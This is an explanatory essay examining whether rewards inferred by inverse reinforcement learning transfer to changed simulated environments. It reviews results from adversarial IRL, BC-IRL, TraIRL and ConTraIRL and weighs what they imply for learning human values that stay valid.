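# What reward transfer in simulated control implies for learning human values that stay valid

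## The hope that inferred values will stay valid

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, introduced it in 1998, and engineers have since used it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

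In simulated locomotion and navigation, a goal inferred from demonstrations can sometimes still train good behaviour when experimenters change the environment after the goal has been learned, while a program that copied the demonstrator's movements fails. This has encouraged a larger hope that a machine could infer what people value from what they do, and that the inferred values would still guide it correctly as the world changes. That hope depends on several assumptions beyond the simulation results, and some of them are not about simulations.

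### A walker and a bricked-up gate

Suppose someone crosses a yard to reach a bench, and a wall with two gates divides the yard. The route through the left gate takes four steps and the route through the right gate takes seven. Researchers would describe this as a Markov decision process. It has states (the walker's possible positions), actions (a step in one of four directions) and dynamics (the probabilities of each next state given the present state and the action). It also has a reward function, a rule that scores states, or states together with actions. Here, each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the bench adds 10. The total over one episode is the return. The left route has a return of 10 − 4 = 6 and the right route 10 − 7 = 3, so a walker who maximises the return goes left. The walker's policy is the rule that determines which action to take in each state.

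An observer can learn from this walker in two ways. Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly on the recorded pairs of position and step, so that it outputs the step the walker took at each position. IRL infers from the same records a reward function under which the observed route is best. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a good policy for that reward by trial and error. The two learners may behave identically as long as the yard doesn't change.

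Now someone bricks up the left gate. The walker's goal is the same, but the dynamics have changed because a step into the left gate no longer leads through it. The cloned policy keeps stepping into the bricks, and if the episode ends after 20 steps, its return is −20. A learner with the correct reward trains again in the altered yard, finds the right-hand gate and gets a return of 3. Reward transfer means learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another.

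That depends on the learner inferring the correct reward function, which the demonstrations can't identify. A second function that matches the first but subtracts 30 points for standing in the right-hand gate fits them equally well, since the walker never went near that gate. Once the left gate is bricked up, the best policy under this second function is to stay on the near side of the wall and lose 20 points, because walking through the right-hand gate would give 10 − 7 − 30 = −27. If the first function is the one the demonstrator actually pursues, a learner that infers the second does no better than the clone. But the second could instead be the true one, and no number of four-step walks through the left gate can show which is.

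### The claim of Ng and Russell

The case for learning the reward rather than the policy usually goes back to a sentence in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. *Learning from humans*, an explanatory article in the online magazine The Gradient, quotes the paper as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the yard example, "Get to the bench quickly" is shorter than a list of steps for every position, and it still applies if a gate is lost.

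Ng and Russell did not offer this as an experimental finding. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests, and they conclude that it "seems natural" to learn the reward when learning from an expert. Arora and Doshi give more of a reason, which they credit to Russell. They explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function stays the same.

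All of this is plausible for the demonstrator's actual reward function, but the one IRL infers can differ from it. In their abstract, Ng and Russell treated it as a key issue that a great many different rewards can make the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, they suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy is most clearly distinguished from worse ones.

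Abbeel and Ng's own method makes the gap easy to see. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w·φ(s), where φ lists the features and w their weights. In driving, the features might record a collision or the lane the car is in. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the total of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate, with later steps counting for less. If the learner's totals come within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then for any weights of length at most 1

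|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The learner therefore does about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. Their guarantee also applies to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. So a learner can pass every test in the original yard with a reward that would fail in the altered one.

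### From transfer to alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. IRL researchers often cite it as a reason their work matters, some more carefully than others. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) begin with the difficulty of designing rewards that align with human values and present IRL as a way to address it. They are more guarded about transfer, writing that IRL "is believed to" give a more transferable description of a task than cloning does, and then examining whether this is true. For example, they ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city.

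The conference talk *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) goes further. A slide on the purposes of IRL includes the line "Ensures AI alignment", with no argument beside it. One should not read too much into a bullet point, but the talk goes on to report rewards that transfer better to new dynamics, and a listener could easily take those results as support for the slide.

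*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) makes the most explicit link between a separate reward and lasting alignment. Malomgré and Simoens argue that current methods mix the safety objective into the policy, so developers must redo the work for each new model. They propose learning a reward model directly from expert data, apart from any policy, and keeping it as a durable asset that people can inspect, edit and reuse. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and offers a research programme, not evidence that such a reward stays correct.

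The alignment literature's distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning helps in judging whether any of this concerns human values in general or only tasks. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from an online series on the subject, defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. This utility function serves as a reward function and may depend on the whole history. It should capture what people care about well enough for the system to exceed human performance, so it must also assign values to situations in which no person has yet acted. Narrow value learning aims only to produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain, as when a program learns which food someone likes or imitates a driver on motorways. The difference is partly one of degree, since a domain can be wide.

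Most IRL research and all the simulated tests of transfer are narrow. A new maze or an altered robot body extends the domain a little. The essay defines the ambitious version in order to examine it, and its author says in the discussion below the text that this version is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

### The argument in five premises

What would have to be true for the simulations to support the ambitious hope? The reasoning can take this form:

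1. In simulation, rewards learned from demonstrations transfer to changed environments where copied policies fail.
2. They transfer because the learning method separates the demonstrator's goal from the dynamics in which the demonstrator pursued it.
3. Human values have a form that such methods can represent.
4. Human behaviour reveals those values through a human model that researchers can specify, that is, through an assumed rule by which a person's values produce their behaviour, mistakes included.
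5. The changes that the future brings resemble the changes that researchers have tested.

Therefore, values inferred from human behaviour will stay valid as the world changes.

None of the works discussed here states the full argument that inferred values will stay valid. They assert some of its premises, assume others to prove a theorem, and don't address the rest.

The best-known support for the claim that learned rewards transfer is Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They report that their method greatly outperforms earlier ones when the environment changes, and they call a policy "a less portable representation for transfer". Villin, Freihaut and colleagues make the comparison more cautiously in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writing that a cloned policy depends on the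 dynamics of its training environment, whereas a reward "can, in principle," transfer to unseen dynamics. Their caution is fair, since behavioural cloning beat every reward-learning method on one of four tasks in the talk by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues attribute their results to disentangling the expert's goals from the dynamics of the environment. They call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. This separation is only possible under certain conditions on the reward and the environment, because a reward can absorb facts about the old dynamics without visibly affecting behaviour there. People's judgements can mix the two in a similar way. Someone asked to rate positions in the yard might rate the left gate highly because it is on the way to the bench, and that rating would be useless once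 the bricks are in. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a proof that, in one constructed example, a reward learned from judgements that mix means with ends leads to severe misalignment, and that even slight mixing can be enough. The example shows that the separation can fail, but not how often it does.

The technical works make assumptions about the form of human values but don't claim that those assumptions are true. Abbeel and Ng assume a weighted sum of known features, as do Villin and colleagues 22 years later. This is often reasonable for a bounded task. But Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is how to express happiness as a function of the states. That problem accounts for most of the difficulty in extending the method from motorway driving to human values.

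These works also assume a model of the human. Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. This is a safe assumption in their experiments, because they produced the demonstrator by training a program on a known reward, which they then hid from the learner. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and they show that an error in this assumption adds to the transfer error in proportion to the expert's suboptimality. Abbeel and Ng suppose only that the expert is trying to optimise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding", but they promise only to match the expert. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal on an online forum, raises a more basic worry. It takes the eventual aim of IRL to be understanding human goals, and points out that typical algorithms assume a finite set of states and often leave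 open how raw observations become a record of human actions. This second problem doesn't arise in simulated control, where everyone agrees on what counts as a step.

None of these authors defends the premise that future changes will resemble the tested ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do prove that a learned reward can transfer to any dynamics, given demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments. But "any dynamics" here means any set of transition probabilities between the same states under the same actions, so the theorem does not cover a future that introduces new states or actions.

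### Better than a copy, or right

Even if every premise were true in the form the experiments support, the argument would have a weakness. The evidence for transfer mostly shows that learned rewards do better than copied policies, which doesn't establish the conclusion that the inferred values are right after the change.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write V_P(π) for the expected return of policy π under new dynamics P, measured with the true reward. Let π_r̂ be the best policy under P for the learned reward r̂, let π_copy be the cloned policy and let π* be the best policy for the true reward. The comparative conclusion is that

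V_P(π_r̂) > V_P(π_copy).

The absolute conclusion is that, for some small tolerance ε and for every P in a stated set of dynamics,

V_P(π*) − V_P(π_r̂) ≤ ε.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define a transferable reward by the second condition, with an added term for randomness in the policy. Villin and colleagues minimise the worst case of the same shortfall. So IRL theorists already use the absolute standard, at least for changes in dynamics.

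In the yard, the clone earns −20 after the change and the best policy earns 3. A learned reward that is somewhat wrong might lead to a meandering route that reaches the bench in 16 steps, for a return of 10 − 16 = −6. That return is 14 points above the clone's and 9 below the best policy's. An experimenter could truthfully report the 14-point gain as successful transfer, but someone who meant to rely on the learned reward would need to know the 9-point shortfall. For human values, we can't measure that shortfall directly, because that would require the true reward, which no one has.

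A comparative win may also matter less as the stakes rise. The clone in the yard fails in an unremarkable way, by walking into a wall. A policy newly trained on a slightly wrong reward competently pursues the wrong goal. Which failure is worse depends on what that goal is, and comparing average returns on locomotion tasks gives little information about that.

### What "valid" could mean

The conclusion also refers to values that "stay valid", a phrase that covers at least three different properties. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

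In the narrowest sense, an inferred reward stays valid if it still produces good behaviour when the dynamics change. The same outcomes matter, and only the way to reach them is different. The bricked-up gate is an example. The simulated transfer tests and the theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also concern this kind of change.

In a more demanding sense, a reward stays valid only if it ranks new kinds of outcome correctly. Suppose the right gate now opens onto a freshly planted flower bed, where every crossing ruins some of the plants. The walker's old demonstrations contain no flower beds. If "flowers trampled" is missing from the list of features, the learned reward cannot give it any weight, and if it is listed but never varied in the demonstrations, they don't determine its weight. Arora and Doshi come close to this case when they say that a learned reward probably "simply needs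 to be extended" to new states, whereas a learned policy might have to be discarded. The comparison is sensible, but extending the reward requires a judgement of value that old behaviour may not contain. People may not yet have decided what they think of the new outcome. A representation of what people value could be called portable values if it still ranked outcomes correctly after such changes, but nothing in the yard example shows that the walker's reward would do so.

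*What is ambitious value learning?* sets this difficulty aside by assuming unlimited computing power and data, including the power to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. Every situation can then be observed, so the essay can ignore the possibility that a shift in circumstances makes the learned utility function invalid. This is a legitimate way to isolate a question, but it means the essay gives no support to the claim that inferred values survive such a shift.

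Values may change, and then "valid" could mean agreement with what people come to value later. In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so watching people in many simulated lives could not produce one consistent utility function. The author suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories intact, but conceded that if different experiences do make for different values, the problem affects any framework in which an AI system maximises expected utility. Another participant hoped that their own goals would stay close to what they now consider most important, whatever order they met new arguments in, but allowed that most people's values might be far less settled. The author broadly agreed that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another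 could end up with different goals.

This last sense can conflict with the narrowest one. If the walker loses interest in the bench and starts sitting under a tree instead, a reward that still leads efficiently to the bench has transferred perfectly across the change of gates but is wrong about what the walker wants. Malomgré and Simoens allow for this by having people continually audit and patch their reward model, and they mention methods that could adapt it when norms change. Keeping a reward valid in this way depends on people noticing that it has gone wrong, whereas the walker's reward needed no attention when the gate closed.

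## What the simulated transfer experiments found

Researchers can test premise 1, that learned rewards transfer to changed environments where copied policies fail, directly in a simulator. They know the true reward there, so they can measure how much a learned reward improves on a copied policy and how far it falls short of the best available result. In the main experiments, whether learned rewards transferred depended heavily on what had changed and how much the learner could find out about the new environment.

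### How a discriminator yields a reward

This line of work starts from adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced. The method trains two programs against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a single step of behaviour came from the expert rather than the learner. The policy improves by producing steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the two until the discriminator does no better than chance.

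A discriminator that can only guess outputs 0.5 for everything, and a constant is useless as a reward. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), ends in exactly this state, so it produces a policy but no reward to carry elsewhere. Fu and colleagues get round the problem by giving the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)].

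Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and π(a|s) the probability that the learner's current policy takes that action. Only f is learned. Rearranging the formula gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π.

The learner trains on this quantity, so f serves as its reward and −log π as a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, which requires exp f = π. At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it still varies even though D is constant.

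That quantity still depends on the old environment. Fu and colleagues show that it equals the advantage of each action, or roughly how much return the expert would lose by taking that action instead of its best one. In the yard, every step of the left route has an advantage of 0, while the steps of the right route add up to 3 − 6 = −3. If a learner trains on these advantages after someone has bricked up the left gate, its best plan is to walk to the left gate and keep stepping into the bricks, because each such step still scores 0 and the right route totals −3. It behaves exactly like the clone, even though it has inferred a reward and trained again in the altered yard.

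To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The terms in h are a potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged under the old dynamics. They are there to absorb whatever the reward owes to the old environment. The researchers then discard h and transfer only g. They tried a version in which g depends on the state alone and another in which it also depends on the action. Under certain conditions, they prove, the state-only version recovers the true reward up to a constant.

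### The moved wall and the disabled ant

A small preliminary test matched the theory's prediction. Fu and colleagues generated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions and rewarded the agent for acting from one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward and trained an optimal policy after they replaced the dynamics. The version that included actions did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

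The two better-known tests use continuous movement. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During the demonstrations it must go left around a wall, and the researchers then move the wall so that it must go right. The second uses a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which has to run forwards. The reward is learned on the intact robot, and the researchers then disable and shrink its two front legs. On the project's web page, Fu, Luo and Levine state that in both tests the reward stays the same and only the dynamics change.

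Mean returns over five runs in the changed environments were as follows (higher is better).

| What the researchers carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, new policy trained | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned state-only reward, new policy trained | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward with actions, new policy trained | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, used unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

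In the maze, training on the state-only reward scored 21 points higher than the copied policy and only 0.37 lower than training on the true reward. This is the clearest result in favour of premise 1, since the copied policy failed and the learned reward did well even by the absolute standard.

The ant result is more mixed. With the learned reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. Copying the old movements could not have produced this gait. But the new policy earned only 41% of the return from training on the true reward. It scored 189 points more than the copied policy and 185 points less than the policy trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues introduce their experiments by saying that such rewards "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior", which fits the maze result much better than the ant result.

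The comparison was also uneven, because the GAIL policy had to act in the new environment without further training, while the learned reward was used to train a new policy there. That extra training was necessary, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The reward that included actions was also used to train a new policy in the new environment, and in the maze that policy still did slightly worse than the GAIL policy.

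Restricting the reward to states lowered performance when the environment did not change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 891.9, against 1839.8 for the version with actions and 1811.2 for the expert. The loss was smaller on the intact ant (1089.3 against 1238.6) and slight on two simpler tasks. Someone who chose between the two versions by how well they reproduced the demonstrations would therefore pick the one that failed both transfer tests.

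Two details of the procedure call for some caution. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by a grid search but did not state which scores guided the search. If they used scores from the changed environments, the true reward there indirectly influenced the result. They also had to keep the discriminator from forgetting earlier policies, because otherwise the rewards learned by the end of training were hard to use for training a new policy from scratch.

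### A repeat with a different algorithm

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with a variant of the method that reuses stored experience and so needs less time in the simulator. The variant used the same state-only reward for both imitation and transfer. It retrained the policy it had already learned instead of starting afresh. Arnob ran ten random seeds, with 50 demonstrations from the five best expert programs.

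In the altered maze the variant reached the goal, but its performance varied widely. On the disabled ant it failed to relearn to run, although it had matched the expert on the intact one. Arnob doesn't conclude that the disabled ant can't relearn to run. Its disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move than the others, and Fu and colleagues had shrunk two legs and enlarged the other two. Arnob suggests that these proportions may have favoured the original method, and asks for tests on more varied bodies. Because the algorithm differed, this failure doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does suggest that the ant's success depended on details of the algorithm or the body, not only on inferring a reward.

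Arnob's experiments also suggest that 315.5 may not be the highest achievable return on the disabled ant. Training directly on the true reward with a newer algorithm gave an average of 1089. If the two simulations score episodes in the same way, the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues obtained is about 12% of the achievable return rather than 41%. The comparison is rough because the implementations differ, and Fu and colleagues' learned reward might also have done better with the newer algorithm. But it shows that a "true reward" score depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

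In another maze test, Arnob let an expert agent act for up to 100 steps before the learner took over. Starting from states that an expert would visit raised the learner's performance and made it more consistent, but this help didn't come from the learned reward.

### New starting points and new targets

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the dynamics the same and changed where the agent starts or what it has to reach. In the yard, this would mean starting the walker from a corner where no one had seen them before. Szot, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial IRL and related methods overfit because they learn to assign high rewards to the demonstrated states and low rewards everywhere else. An agent that starts far from the demonstrations then gets little indication of which way to go.

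Their method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy on the current reward and measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. With ψ for the parameters of the reward and θ(ψ) for the policy parameters that result from training on it, the error is

L(ψ) = E[(π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)²],

averaged over the expert's recorded states s and actions a. The method then adjusts ψ to reduce this error. Since the learner explores while it trains, the reward has to be informative in places the expert never visited.

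In a simple test, four demonstrations showed a point moving to the centre of a plane. The researchers then used the learned rewards to train new policies from starting positions that didn't overlap with the original ones. With the BC-IRL reward, the point finished an average of 0.04 from the goal. With the adversarial IRL reward, it finished an average of 0.53 away, with a very large standard error of 0.78 over three seeds. When the policy trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the adversarial reward brought the point to within 0.08. That reward peaked in nearly the right place, but it was so flat around the peak that the policy took a long time to find it. A learned reward can therefore peak close to the best outcome and still be hard to train a policy with.

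A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets lay inside a cube 20 cm wide. The test cubes were up to 55 cm wide, and the largest had about 21 times the volume of the demonstration cube. The success rates below are means over three seeds.

| What the researchers carried over | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
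|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial IRL reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| BC-IRL policy | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial IRL policy | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Behavioural cloning policy | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

For the 40 cm cube, both learned rewards did far better than the clone, consistent with premise 1. The 55 cm cube widened the range of target positions but kept the same arm and task. There, the adversarial reward did no better than the clone, even though it was used to train a new policy in the test environment. The BC-IRL reward still did best, but about a quarter of its attempts failed. Szot and colleagues found a similar ordering with a three-fingered robot that learned from a single demonstration, where the BC-IRL reward left the fingers about half as far from the goal.

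### Learning from more than one body

All these methods learn from an expert in one environment, which gives them little evidence about which features of the behaviour reflect the goal and which reflect the circumstances. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use demonstrations from two environments. In their ant experiment, they disable a different pair of legs in each source environment and a third pair in the target. They reason that the torso moves in much the same way in all three cases, so a reward based on its movement could transfer.

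TraIRL looks for such common features automatically. One neural network compresses states from both source bodies into shorter descriptions, and a separate network for each body reconstructs the full states. A discriminator pushes the descriptions to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's. TraIRL then learns a reward as a function of the short description, without demonstrations from the target.

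On Half-Cheetah, with one leg or the other disabled in the sources and neither in the target, a policy trained on the transferred reward earned 5,835, or 91% of the expert's 6,420. On two versions of the ant with new pairs of disabled legs, such policies earned 87% and 88% of the expert's return. The best rival method earned between 70% and 77% on the same three targets. These are the strongest results for a change in dynamics without demonstrations from the target. But every method in the comparison was developed to cope with varying environments, so the results don't show that copied policies fail.

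The source environments also showed the learner the kind of change it would face in the target, since they differ from each other, as well as from the target, in which legs are disabled. Gui and Doshi expect transfer to work when good behaviour in the source and target has similar short descriptions, and they report a case where this condition didn't hold and transfer failed. For the successful cases, they measured how closely the descriptions matched, but they did so using expert behaviour in the target, which wouldn't be available where someone actually needed to transfer a reward.

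The most ambitious experiment changed the task itself. Demonstrations showed a simulated robot feeding a disabled person, who sat still in one source environment and had tremors in the other. In the target environment, the robot had to scratch the person's itch. The transferred reward led to a return of −3.82, against −1.18 for the expert and −10.07 for the next best method. But the researchers had added a fixed bonus there for reaching the goal states. The learned reward may therefore have helped the robot move its hand precisely towards a person, while the researchers specified what the hand should reach. All methods received the same bonus, so the comparison between them is fair, but the experiment doesn't show a method inferring a new goal from old behaviour.

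### New pairings of goals and dynamics

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when both the goal and the dynamics vary. In its experiments, the learner has already encountered the target's dynamics with a different goal and the target's goal under different dynamics, but never the two together. The method learns one compressed description of states for the dynamics and another for the goal, then rewards the learner for reaching states that resemble the expert's in both respects.

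ConTraIRL needs a lot of information to do this. The environment supplies labels for the current dynamics, the goal and the phase of each state, such as standing, walking or running. The method also gets 20% of the states from one expert run in the target environment. The learner practises in the target environment while the method is still learning the reward, so this is reward transfer only in a loose sense. Because the reward takes the dynamics label as an input, someone has to identify the new dynamics before using the reward.

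With this help, ConTraIRL achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's return on four simulated running and swimming tasks. TraIRL achieved 50% to 57%. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, both methods achieved 96% to 98%, so TraIRL's lower returns came from the new pairings of goal and dynamics, not from new dynamics alone.

The few expert states from the target turn out to matter enormously. On Half-Cheetah, Gui and colleagues reduced their number and got these fractions of the expert's return:

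| Share of one target expert run supplied | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Successor feature matching | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Nothing transferred without expert states from the target environment, and Gui and colleagues say that transfer without them is outside the scope of their work. With 20% of the states, successor feature matching, an imitation method that never learns an explicit reward, earned 88% to 90% of the expert's return across the four tasks, only five to seven percentage points behind ConTraIRL. Most of the success in this experiment seems to come from having expert states from the new environment, with a modest further gain from the learned reward.

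The separation of goal from dynamics was also incomplete. A classifier trained to guess the goal from the description that was supposed to contain only the dynamics was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a more realistic simulation, robots fed people, gave them drinks or scratched their itches among unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 31% for the next best method and 4% for TraIRL.

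### How the conditions compare

The experiments differ too much for their scores to be placed on one scale. The table gives their conditions. Every learner practised in the changed environment, so the last column lists only what else it received.

| Experiment | True reward | Source of the demonstrations | What changed | What stayed fixed | Extra help from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, maze | Reach the goal | Program trained on the true reward | Position of the wall | Goal and moving point | None |
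| Fu and colleagues, ant | Run forwards | Program trained on the true reward | Two front legs disabled and shrunk | Task and available actions | None |
| Arnob, maze and ant | As above | 50 runs by the five best programs trained on the true reward | As above | As above | None, except expert-chosen starts in one maze test |
| Szot and colleagues, point | Reach the centre | Four expert runs | Starting positions | Goal and dynamics | None |
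| Szot and colleagues, arm | Reach the target | 100 expert runs | Range of target positions | Arm and dynamics | None |
| Gui and Doshi, runners | Run | Experts with two different sets of disabled legs | Which legs work | Task and available actions | None |
| Gui and Doshi, care robot | Scratch an itch | Experts at feeding, in two conditions | The task | Robot, and the need to reach a precise area | Bonus for reaching the goal |
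| Gui and colleagues, runners | Meet a movement goal, such as a set speed | Experts in several pairings of goal and dynamics | The pairing | Each goal and each dynamics already seen | Goal, dynamics and phase labels; 20% of the states of one expert run |
| Gui and colleagues, care robot | Feed, give a drink or scratch | Experts in several pairings of task and obstacles | The pairing | Each task and each obstacle layout already seen | As for the runners |

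### How strong the support for premise 1 is

The experiments show that reward transfer can happen. In the maze, and for the arm with moderately distant targets, a copied policy did badly, while a learned reward trained good behaviour with no extra help from the target.

There is much less evidence for the broader reading usually given to Premise 1, that learned rewards generally transfer where copied policies fail. Only Fu and colleagues and Szot and colleagues directly compared learned rewards with policies carried over unchanged, and in both papers at least one learned reward did no better than the copied policy. In the talk by Kleine Buening and colleagues, cloning also outperformed reward learning on one task. Whether a reward transfers seems to depend on the method, the form of the reward and the size of the change, so learning a reward from demonstrations isn't enough to ensure that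 it transfers.

Recovery was also often partial. The fractions of expert return are a little arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score would change them. The ant's score of 130.3 is 41% of the way from zero to the score for the true reward, but 51% of the way there from the copied policy's score. Either way, a large part of the possible return was missing. The higher figures come from experiments in which the learner saw the kind of change in advance or was given expert states from the target.

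Most of these results also come from the people who developed the winning method. Adversarial IRL nearly matched the true reward in the maze test from its original paper, but had a 34% success rate in the hardest arm test by Szot and colleagues. TraIRL earned about 90% of the expert's return in its first paper and about half in the next one. The later tests were harder, so the drops aren't a sign of bad faith, but researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Arnob partially repeated the maze and ant tests, also while proposing a new method, and got one success and one failure.

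Finally, the tasks are few and similar. In nearly all of them, a simulated body has to move in some direction or reach some place, and several papers use the same ant and Half-Cheetah. All the successes also required practice in the changed environment, where a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage. Premise 1 is therefore well supported only in a weaker form: on some simulated movement tasks, some methods infer a reward that, after a limited change to the environment, trains better behaviour than a copied policy produces, provided the learner can practise in the changed environment.

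## When a reward learned in one environment holds in another

According to Premise 2, rewards transfer in simulation because the learning method separates the demonstrator's goal from the dynamics in which the demonstrator pursued it. A good score in an altered maze can't establish this by itself, because a reward that still contains facts about the old maze may happen to work in the new one. Theorems are more informative because they describe which rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour, and whether those rewards would lead to the same policy after the dynamics change. Some theorems guarantee transfer to any dynamics, while others rule out a guarantee after even the slightest change. They differ because they make different assumptions, and those assumptions matter a great deal for human values.

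### How a reward absorbs the old dynamics

Potential shaping adds terms built from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here r is the original reward, and the discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it, but the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to γΦ(s′) and cancels the gain. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, every route from a given starting state loses only that state's potential, so the best route stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that an observer of optimal behaviour can't in general tell a reward from its shaped versions, unless the observer restricts the candidate rewards in advance.

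A small example shows how this can ruin transfer. An agent starts at S. A step left takes it to L, and the next step takes it to a goal worth 1, where the episode ends. A wall blocks the way right, so a step right leaves the agent at S. Let γ be 0.9, and let V be the best discounted return available from a state. Then V(L) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(S) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The advantages at S, which measure each action against the best one, are

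A(S, left) = 0.9 × V(L) − V(S) = 0.81 − 0.81 = 0

A(S, right) = 0.9 × V(S) − V(S) = 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081.

These advantages equal the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V, and they are what unrestricted adversarial IRL learns. They cause no problems in the original environment, because a learner trained on them goes left.

The wall now moves to block the way left from S and open the way right to R, which is one step from the goal. The learner has stored a score of 0 for stepping left at S and −0.081 for stepping right. Stepping from R to the goal scores 0 because it is the best action at R. The route to the goal therefore totals −0.081, while pushing left against the wall totals 0 however long it lasts, so the learner pushes against the wall. With the true reward, it would go right, for a discounted return of 0.81.

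The failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. If it had attached the scores to the states before and after each step rather than to the action, staying at S would score 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, whichever action caused it, and moving from S to R would score 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A learner with this table would go right. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a shaped reward that scores the actual next state preserves preferences under all dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. The failure occurs when the learner scores an action by the state it used to lead to. The demonstrations give the learner no reason to prefer the safer table, because a step right always led back to S in the old environment.

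### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by learning a reward that depends only on the current state. Their main theorem is that this learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the current state, the learned reward yields the optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

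The argument is short. Let φ(s) be the difference between the learned and true rewards. If both rewards yield the same policy, there is some function f for which

φ(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

for every action in s, where E[f(s′)] is the average of f over the states the action may lead to. The left side doesn't mention the action, so this average must be the same whatever the agent does. If each action has one certain outcome, f must take the same value at every state reachable in one step from s. The links then spread this equality through the whole environment, so f is constant and φ is too. Adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the agent can't lengthen or shorten the episode.

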